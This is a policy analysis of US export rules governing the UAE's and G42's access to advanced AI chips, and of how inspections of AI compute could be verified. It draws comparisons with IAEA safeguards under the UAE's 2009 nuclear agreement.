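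Licensing had regularly let BIS attach conditions, such as those it set for G42 in November 2025. BIS now expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule affects. The conditions on earlier licences presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under them, but chips that arrive without a licence bring no new conditions. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports Core42's view that the change would make AI more secure. The rule adds no security measures for the companies' clusters, so any such gain would have to come from their own systems or from unpublished terms.

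Military use does not exempt a building in the UAE from the Additional Protocol. The July rule, by contrast, lets the Emirati armed forces receive the most advanced American chips without a licence and does not provide for inspections of how they use them.

### The deadline for G42 and Core42

G42 and Core42 have approval for 270 days. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The binding text contains the expiry date but not this condition. It ends the approval automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the companies might lose their approval even if they become U.S. companies.

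If the companies apply to keep their status, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide and must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The law firm Akin, in an article on Mondaq, expects the decision to depend on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. BIS could ask for audits or site access at that point, but the rule does not require it to.

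Nobody outside the US government seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control specialists had never seen such a condition. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. It could also put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. G42 has said only that it will comply with all requirements. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure for it.

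American ownership of G42 could give American authorities more access than an inspection clause would. Prosecutors could then probably use the Cloud Act to seek G42 customers' records without asking the Emirati government. The 2009 nuclear agreement required nothing comparable, and the Emirati nuclear company remained Emirati-owned.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

A company that cannot buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo.

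BIS measures that amount by adding up the chips' "total processing performance" and sets the threshold at 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large cluster.

G42's approved status does not exempt it from this rule. BIS noted in July that approval does not override licence requirements based on how a buyer uses the goods, and the new requirement is in the same part of the regulations. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, the chips' combined score would be 15.8 million, and a seller who knew of the arrangement would need a licence to ship additional advanced chips to the data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers American operators in the UAE.

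BIS relies on the companies that sell the chips to find out who uses them. A seller must get information from the data centre's operator about how it vets its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. G42 could therefore lose its supply of new chips for a cluster if it kept its customer checks there secret, even if no American official had asked to enter the building.

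The rule also depends partly on what the chips compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the restriction can cover a customer from an unrestricted country that is training advanced models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. It therefore relies on the seller's inquiries and report to distinguish these uses, and a dishonest customer could make both inaccurate.

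Data centres that already supplied significant computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. The UAE could therefore lose the place in Group A:5 that it gained in July.

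The rule may not survive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose all of the rule. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

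The November rule also requires a licence for chips going to the UAE. The July rule had already kept this requirement, with the same kind of exemption for approved recipients. By Akin's reading, BIS stated the UAE's exemption for the most powerful class of chips only in its explanation of the July rule, not in the regulation itself. This may be why Holland & Knight describe the November requirement as new. The November rule probably wrote existing practice into the regulation instead of tightening it.

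The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which the Biden administration set up in 2024. The programme let vetted data centres abroad receive chips without individual licences, provided their operators agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. The UAE's approved companies now have a similar exemption, but with no published requirement to accept such reviews.

### The nuclear agreement as a credential

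Emirati officials use the nuclear agreement to argue that the country can be trusted with chips. The embassy's page on AI cooperation lists the 2009 agreement as one of three entries under "Track Record of Trust". The embassy also presents the AI partnership as continuing the country's record of protecting sensitive American technology "like nuclear energy". The page has "gold standard" as a heading, and a G42 spokesperson used the phrase in October 2025 for the measures that keep chips from reaching China.

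The phrase "gold standard" has lost much of its nuclear meaning. The UAE has published no promise about AI comparable to its renunciation of enrichment, such as a limit on the size of the models that anyone may train there. The embassy's nuclear entry mentions cooperation with the United States under the 123 agreement but leaves out the IAEA, the Additional Protocol and the renunciation of enrichment. It presents the nuclear programme as proof that the UAE is a reliable American partner, not that it is willing to admit international inspectors.

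The evidence for the UAE's record on chips is also weaker than the evidence for its nuclear record. No independent body has published a finding about its chips comparable to the IAEA's broader conclusion on its nuclear material. BIS expressed confidence in Emirati controls in July, but the same announcement cited the UAE's military support and investments, so it is weak evidence of how well G42 guards its clusters.

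The embassy also lists an arrangement closer to inspection, in which US customs officers at Abu Dhabi's airport examine travellers bound for the United States and enforce American law. The UAE thus already lets foreign officials carry out inspections on its soil, although these officers work for its closest military partner and check only US-bound travellers.

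## What inspectors would need at an AI cluster and where the nuclear model does not fit

Inspectors could count the chips in an Emirati AI cluster with methods much like those the IAEA uses for fuel assemblies at Barakah, but they could not yet reliably determine what the chips had computed. A cap on AI training limits computation, so most AI verification research is on this problem. The published experiments cover single chips, and none appears to cover a working cluster of the size the UAE is building.

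### What the proposals would have inspectors check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the job into four checks. Suppose G42 declares that one of its clusters spent a year answering users' questions and training one permitted model. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

- the cluster really did the declared work;
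- the declared model complies with the rules, for example by passing a required safety test;
- the cluster did no other work on a large scale;
- nobody in the country has another large cluster out of sight.

A violator would exploit the weakest of the four checks, so strength in the other three would not make up for it. The fourth resembles the check that the IAEA could not make in Iraq.

The proposals give inspectors different jobs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a system of chip accounts in which inspectors would check a sample of chips, compare buildings with their plans, review camera footage and visit suspicious sites at short notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* would also have them read activity logs stored on the chips, look for tampering and review training records. They could also visit AI developers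 to review code and interview staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster. Baker and colleagues rely less on visits and propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

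*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Overall, the proposals pay more attention to monitoring known clusters than to finding hidden ones.

Few of the methods are ready to use:

| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a sample of chips against a list | Whether declared chips are present | Feasible now |
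| Power sensor on a chip's cable | Whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing other work | Demonstrated on one chip |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the run happened as declared | Designed, but defences against faked records are unfinished |
| Signed records from the chips | Which code and data produced a model | Limited versions exist, with doubtful security |
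| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Designed, but the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which includes destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

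### Declarations

The nearest AI equivalent of a state's nuclear declarations would be a register listing the identifier, type and location of every advanced chip. Baker's hypothetical agreement would also register the machines that make the chips. It would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them.

An operator could also declare its building plans and power capacity, which inspectors could compare with the chip list. At 2 kilowatts each, all 35,000 chips that the United States authorised G42 to buy in 2025 would draw 70 megawatts. A building that can power and cool 100 megawatts of equipment has room for another 15,000, and the operator would have to explain the spare capacity, which might be for planned expansion.

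Even a list of locations can be sensitive. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use one to choose targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The danger is real in the UAE, where attackers have already hit data centres.

Declarations of what the chips did would be far more sensitive. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training code and data, and data from users. Nuclear accounts state how much material a country has, whereas these declarations would contain the product itself. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that operators submit them only through systems that let inspectors run tests on them without copying them.

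### Counting 35,000 chips

Suppose G42's 35,000 chips are all in one cluster and inspectors want to know whether any have gone elsewhere. Baker, following the researcher Yonadav Shavit, describes a simple check. The inspectors choose chip identifiers at random from the operator's list, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they confirm that each one is there.

If inspectors check n chips out of N, each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that d missing chips all escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this at 5 percent and solving for n gives the sample needed for 95 percent confidence of finding at least one missing chip:

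n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

This is the same method as for dummy fuel assemblies, with a small correction, (d − 1)/2, because inspectors never check the same chip twice. The table also shows how much the missing chips could compute in 90 days if each could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed.

| Missing chips | Share of the cluster | Chips to check | Operations the missing chips could perform in 90 days |
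|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 10 percent | 29 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 350 | 1 percent | 297 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 35 | 0.1 percent | 2,870 | 1 × 10^23 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). At the assumed speed, 350 missing chips would need about four and a half years to do that much work. Inspectors could probably detect their absence by checking less than 1 percent of the cluster, so sampling works well for detecting the losses that matter most.

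However, missing chips could be used between visits. If 90 days is long enough for a serious violation, inspectors have to repeat the check about four times a year, examining roughly 1,200 chips a year to detect a loss of 350. In a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, 1,200 checks would use up about 1 percent of the cluster's annual capacity. Checking enough chips to detect a loss of 35 would use up about 9 percent.

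The method fails if the operator can copy an identifier onto another chip or fill the gaps with borrowed chips. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery and having inspectors watch the exits during a count.

Even if every chip is present, all 35,000 could have spent the previous three months training a forbidden model.

### Seals, cameras and building plans

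A seal on a reactor vessel at Barakah can stay in place from one refuelling to the next, but technicians at an AI cluster need to reach the servers much more often to repair them. Seals would therefore be more practical on stored chips and on the inspectors' own instruments than on working servers. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers, but they list designing and manufacturing them among the tasks still to do.

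Cameras would be easy to introduce, since data centres already use them for security, and they could show someone removing a server or interfering with a sensor. They would not show a company breaking a cap on training, because an engineer can do that by starting a different program, perhaps from another country, without moving any equipment. Cameras are more useful in a spent-fuel pond, where nobody can divert a fuel assembly without moving it.

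Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. This is easiest during construction. Much of the UAE's planned capacity is still unbuilt, so inspectors who started soon could observe its construction.

### Environmental sampling

Baker finds "no obvious analogues" in AI for environmental sampling. In Iran, inspectors used the method to find particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites, and the government struggled to explain them.

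A chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no comparable residue. The trained model and the operator's logs are evidence, but the operator can copy those files elsewhere and delete the originals. The extra heat and electricity use end when the training does. Inspectors at an AI cluster would therefore have to take measurements while the chips are running, or obtain records that the operator could not have altered.

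### Reading a chip's work from its power supply

Electricity use is the closest thing to a physical trace. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training or running one of 17 openly available language models, or doing one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A program then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

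The method works because training follows a repeating pattern that inference lacks. In each training step, the model processes some data, the software calculates how to change the model's weights, and then it updates them. Inference involves only the first stage. Much of the update is spent moving data in and out of memory, which causes a brief dip in the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the program on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator using them would need more time or more chips.

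This result is promising, but it comes from one chip and fairly small models. An operator with months to prepare might find better disguises. If the 3 percent error rate held across 35,000 chips, a single round of readings would misclassify about 1,000 of them, so inspectors would need repeated readings before they accused anyone. They would also need physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect they would have to be on site continuously.

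Chips already report their own power use and temperature, but the operator's software handles these reports, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines whether a chip's current fits the work its operator has declared. Its measurements also come from an H200.

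### Permitted and forbidden work on the same chips

Knowing that a chip is training a model would be enough to show a violation only if the rule banned all training at that cluster. If the rule capped training instead, some training would be legal, and an illegal run could use the same chips, building and staff.

The UAE's complete ban on enrichment spared the IAEA this difficulty. A closer nuclear comparison would be an enrichment plant in a country that may legally enrich, where inspectors have to work out whether the operator has enriched beyond the declared level. Baker notes that some states have accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, so such inspection is possible, but the UAE has no experience of it.

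Inspectors could check whether a training run was legal by repeating part of it. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy and redo the calculation on computers they trust. If the result roughly matched the next saved copy, the record would probably be genuine. Inspectors might need to repeat only a few of the 2,160 hours in a 90-day run. However, an operator might be able to fabricate the saved copies, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

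To detect an undeclared run, inspectors would have to account for all the chips' working time, because repeating the declared runs would not reveal it. Over 90 days, 35,000 chips provide 3.15 million chip-days. If sensors showed that the chips had been busy throughout but the declared work explained only 2.5 million chip-days, the unexplained 650,000 would equal about 7,200 chips working for the whole period. Small violations could still fall within the margin of error.

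The chips themselves could keep the records by signing a statement of which code and data produced each model. Nvidia and other companies have built or announced a related feature called confidential computing, which lets someone run an agreed test on data without seeing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot fix such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost about $120 billion.

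Network taps would avoid relying on the chips' own security. They could record a sample of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors could compare with the declared work, but tapping every link would require redesigned networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a narrower measure, fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves the cluster. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to check that the operator had shown them the real data. The paper does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules.

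*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how to check a different claim, that a particular model produced a particular answer. The operator locks in a record of every intermediate value in the calculation. The inspector then traces a random path from the answer back to the input and checks that each value on it follows from the ones before. This could expose an operator who had secretly substituted another model, but it would not reveal work the operator had not declared.

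Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and each person who knows about a violation might report it. But a government could limit that knowledge to a small, trusted group, and the group would shrink further if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

### Finding undeclared clusters

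Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. But inspectors would first need a reason to suspect the site. The IAEA has had the same difficulty. According to Baker, it investigated undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look.

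Large clusters are easier to spot than centrifuge halls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Stargate UAE, at 1 gigawatt, would be 100 times that size, but a hidden cluster of 350 chips would need less than 1 megawatt. If the UAE replaces its single campus with smaller, protected sites, inspectors will learn less from satellite images.

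The supply chain gives AI inspectors an advantage over nuclear inspectors. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors could therefore register each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. If a chip never arrived, they would have reason to suspect a hidden cluster.

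Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to their owners but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific data centres. The UAE is probably an easier case than most, because the American licences that sellers needed before the July 2026 exemptions should have left records of many of the advanced chips there.

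Advance notice would hamper AI inspectors more than it hampers the IAEA. A swab may still find uranium in a warehouse after the owner has cleared it, but if the owner removed a few hundred chips the night before a visit, inspectors might find only an empty room with a large power supply.

### Managed access and trade secrets

Managed access works at nuclear sites because inspectors can often check what they need to without seeing secret information. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

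At an AI cluster, inspectors may need access to the same file the operator needs to keep secret, the model's weights. Someone has to run a model to test whether it complies with the rules, and anyone who copies its weights has the finished product. By contrast, a thief with stolen centrifuge drawings would still have to build the centrifuges. Inference records could also contain customers' medical questions or business plans.

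Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" for the tests. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the operator would guard the room and control every outside connection. A complete model could go in, but only a short answer, such as pass or fail, could come out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly suggests giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

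The IAEA's record on confidentiality is somewhat reassuring. In a 1998 report that Baker quotes, the agency said there had been no substantiated case since 1970 of it disclosing confidential safeguards information. But it was mostly protecting inventories and plant designs, whereas a thief with enough chips could start using a leaked AI model the same day.

### No agreed "significant quantity"

Computation has no counterpart to the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use loosely, as the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months. In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 operations as an emerging threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run. The threshold was supposed to rise over time so that it would keep covering only the largest models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less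 computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

At the speed assumed earlier, G42's 35,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 83 days. If better methods cut the computation needed to train the same model to a tenth, 3,500 chips could train it in the same time. Inspectors would then have to worry about smaller losses of chips and smaller hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of the system to fail, because small sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

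AI hardware also changes quickly, whereas the reactors at Barakah should use much the same kind of fuel for decades. Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that their method works on chips other than the H200, and G42's licence was for a newer chip.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before cheaper versions spread.

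### Customers in other countries

People who rent chips in a cluster near Abu Dhabi may never enter the UAE. A customer in Singapore could start a forbidden training run on the cluster for a company registered elsewhere. Inspectors might detect the run without learning who was responsible.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. That would work only if the companies knew their customers, and just two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require companies to check who their customers are. The American rule of November 2026 already puts pressure on data centres to make these checks, though for a different purpose.

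Emirati companies could also rent chips abroad, where inspectors in the UAE would not see them. An AI agreement would need to include a duty to declare such rentals, much like the Additional Protocol's duty to declare fuel-cycle research abroad.

### Switching off what inspectors cannot check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires operators to switch off a cluster's chips if the available verification methods do not give enough assurance. Inspectors or approved instruments must then keep confirming that the chips stay off, which is much easier than checking what running chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort.

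With today's tools, a strict reading of that rule could leave a large cluster idle for years, a problem the UAE never faced at Barakah.

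## Whether the UAE would consent to AI inspections

The UAE would probably let American officials check American chips at its AI clusters, because it has already accepted some checks of this kind. It might let international inspectors into declared clusters if the United States and rival host countries admitted them too. It is unlikely to let international inspectors visit other sites at short notice.

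These judgements are inferences from the country's record and interests. The two Emirati officials who have come closest to arguing from the nuclear precedent wanted to show that the UAE looks after sensitive technology, and neither proposed letting inspectors check what the chips compute. UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) reports that Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba cited the nuclear programme in May 2025 when describing a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that buy American technology. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a think-tank report on a visit by American researchers, records that an unnamed Emirati official made a similar comparison to them in late 2024.

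### A supplier able to refuse

The United States has more power over the UAE's chips than it had over the UAE's reactors. In 2009 the UAE could buy reactors from France or South Korea, although avoiding American parts and expertise was hard. The Washington Institute calls the renunciation of enrichment a "crucial prerequisite" for American nuclear equipment and services. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese firms can produce. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, works with the chip companies Cerebras and Qualcomm, but American export controls apply to both.

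For a time, the United States limited G42's chip purchases. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000. The export rule of July 2026 then let G42 buy chips without a licence and added no public requirement to admit inspectors. Just Security concluded that the administration had "handed away" control over computing power.

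The United States would keep some leverage after delivering chips, because they need replacing. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the useful life of chips at three to five years, and they consider the threat to refuse future licences the strongest American tool. Under the preliminary agreement that Lawfare describes, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If each chip lasted four years, G42 would build up a stock of 400,000 and then need 100,000 a year to replace the oldest. If American sales then stopped, G42 would have half its chips left after two years. A reactor supplier has no comparable leverage, since reactors run for decades and several countries sell fuel.

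The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also act quickly. The Federal Register text shows that it treated the July rule as exempt from advance notice and public comment, and it could presumably tighten the terms in the same way. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and the bureau has linked renewal to G42 becoming a US company. EnterpriseAM reported three possible purposes for this condition. It may be a checkpoint in case AI technology reaches China, in which case BIS could ask for audits in April. It may also be a way to get more investment, or a stake in G42 like the one the administration took in the chipmaker Intel, neither of which would require an inspector.

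The UAE also has leverage. EnterpriseAM points out that it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. G42's American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington, and the war with Iran has made American bases in the Gulf more important. Just Security reports that before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

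The United States can still refuse to supply the UAE, as it could in 2009. It has used that power mainly to keep chips away from China and to attract Emirati investment, and it would have to weigh any demand for compute verification against both aims.

### Giving up what it lacked, and opening what it wants

The UAE gave up little in the nuclear agreement because it had no enrichment industry. But its leaders want to build AI computing capacity, which is the best reason to doubt that the precedent carries over.

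The UAE's national AI strategy projects that AI will add $91 billion to the economy by 2031, and government strategists told CSIS that they wanted it to provide 20 percent of non-oil GDP by then. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* says the country wants to be "the AI version of an oil state". The UAE also develops its own models. In September 2025, while still waiting for chip licences, it released K2 Think, an open-source model designed to reason through problems at low cost, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute. The UAE had no comparable nuclear programme when it promised not to enrich uranium. A ban on training large models would affect a programme that already has staff, money and the backing of the ruling family.

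However, a country can open an activity to inspection without giving it up. The UAE's Additional Protocol and its renunciation of enrichment were separate commitments, and many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol without renouncing enrichment. Japan, for example, enriches uranium under IAEA inspection. Similarly, the UAE could keep training AI models within an agreed limit and let inspectors confirm that it had done so.

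Such a limit might also interfere with Emirati plans less than it first appears. K2 Think is a low-cost model, so a cap aimed at the largest training runs might well not affect its successors. G42 executives told CSIS that they hoped to build about 5 gigawatts of data centres in the country and use most of them to run finished models. One executive supported letting the United States keep the newest chips to itself for a period such as six months, which suggests that some people at the company could accept being slightly behind the leaders.

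The reply answers only part of the objection. Openness would be a larger concession than it was in 2009, when inspectors had almost nothing to look at. G42's clusters hold customers' data and valuable models, and may run work for the state's security services. CSIS cites reporting on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled company, much of which G42 reportedly absorbed. A government with such work to hide would worry about inspectors whatever the limit on training. And if the limit were low enough to stop models that the UAE intended to build, accepting inspection would also mean renouncing those models.

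The 2009 decision is therefore poor evidence that the UAE would agree to stop training large models. It is better evidence that the UAE would agree to inspection if it got more in return than it did in 2009.

### Equal terms with the neighbours

G42 already complains that its rivals face lighter rules. An executive told CSIS that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing customers as a result. The executive wanted the United States to standardise its requirements and apply them to companies worldwide. Inspecting only Emirati clusters would add to this grievance.

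The government's consent may depend on how its neighbours are treated. One official objected to the UAE's old export category because it was "grouped with our crazy neighbors", in effect asking for better treatment than they get. The July rule granted that. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to want a similar arrangement now. If those countries obtain chips without admitting inspectors, Emirati leaders will find it hard to justify admitting any. They have already seen Saudi Arabia hold out for years and get lighter inspections in its nuclear agreement with the US.

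In one recent example of equal conditions, the Commerce Department approved chips for both G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, and made both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish these requirements so that companies would know what to expect. Publishing them would also let the UAE and Saudi governments each check that the other had accepted the same terms, which neither can easily do now.

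### What the UAE's reputation would gain

The UAE had to reassure Washington about smuggling to Iran in 2009, and now has to do the same about China. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies, but the holdings reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same national security adviser as G42, and CSIS doubted that this was a real divestment. Inspection could give American officials better evidence than a company's assurances.

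The UAE evidently values this kind of credit. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* still calls the country's nuclear development "a global model of safety and transparency". After G42 announced its chip-tracking scheme in February 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised the "total transparency" the scheme could give American policymakers (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

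But the UAE has already received much of the reward. Five months after announcing a voluntary pilot, it joined the export category for the United States' closest partners. In the nuclear case, the United States made a binding Additional Protocol a condition of exports, so the UAE had to accept the protocol before receiving any.

Inspection could also damage G42's reputation with its customers. The company sells "sovereign AI", which promises governments in the Middle East and Africa that they can use its computing power while keeping legal and political control over their data. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" because American law would then apply. International inspectors with limited powers would be less of a threat than American prosecutors, but G42 would have to convince its customers of that.

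### No inspectorate to invite

When the UAE signed its Additional Protocol, the IAEA was ready to apply it. AI has no equivalent body, so even if Emirati leaders endorsed inspections, they would have no international agency to invite.

American checks, by contrast, already had a legal basis. CSIS saw G42 documents that listed conformity inspections among the requirements of G42's American export licences, along with keeping records and reporting breaches to BIS. Contractors to the US Defense Department reportedly audited data centres that Microsoft operated with G42. Emirati officials also welcomed the American programme for vetted data centres abroad as a promising step, even though it required members to accept on-site reviews by US officials. That form of inspection ended because BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, not because the UAE rejected it.

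### The companies and customers inside the buildings

Emirati consent would not be enough, because American companies run much of the computing. Lawfare describes a split in which they would receive 400,000 of every 500,000 chips. If only G42 admitted inspectors, four-fifths of the new chips would go uninspected.

Ownership is often mixed even within one building. In late 2024 G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that Microsoft is also G42's biggest customer and has a seat on its board. An inspector at one of these sites would need an Emirati company to open the building, Microsoft to give access to the servers, and possibly the customers to explain what they were running. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that American companies can see only some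 of what customers do with their chips, so Microsoft might be unable to tell an inspector how the servers were being used.

The UAE can order companies on its territory to admit inspectors, as its Additional Protocol already obliges it to do for the IAEA. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so Microsoft might need a licence before showing technical details to an inspector from another country. This would be a particular problem with Chinese inspectors, whom China would surely want in the team.

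Some customers have legal reasons to object to inspections. M42, G42's healthcare company, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024, and Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data in the country. G42's cloud software encrypts data so that foreign governments could not read it even if they obtained it. Inspectors could still count the chips and measure their power use without reading customers' data. They would need the customer's cooperation, or a secure system for running tests, to examine the model itself.

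The sale of G42 to American investors would give the US government even more say over whether to allow inspections. Just Security wrote in July that Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors", though G42 has said only that it will comply with its obligations. If the sale happened, American-owned companies would control nearly all the largest clusters in the UAE, and an international inspectorate would have to negotiate with the US government about almost every one.

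### The American national-security exclusion

The United States has never accepted all the IAEA safeguards that the UAE has. Its Additional Protocol lets it exclude activities and places on national-security grounds, a right that the UAE lacks. The United States could insist on this exemption because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and does not require such states to accept safeguards.

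No treaty divides countries into two classes for AI, so if the United States demanded the same exclusion in an AI agreement, the UAE could reasonably ask for one too. Its armed forces are now allowed to buy advanced American chips without a licence, so it would also have chips to exclude from inspection.

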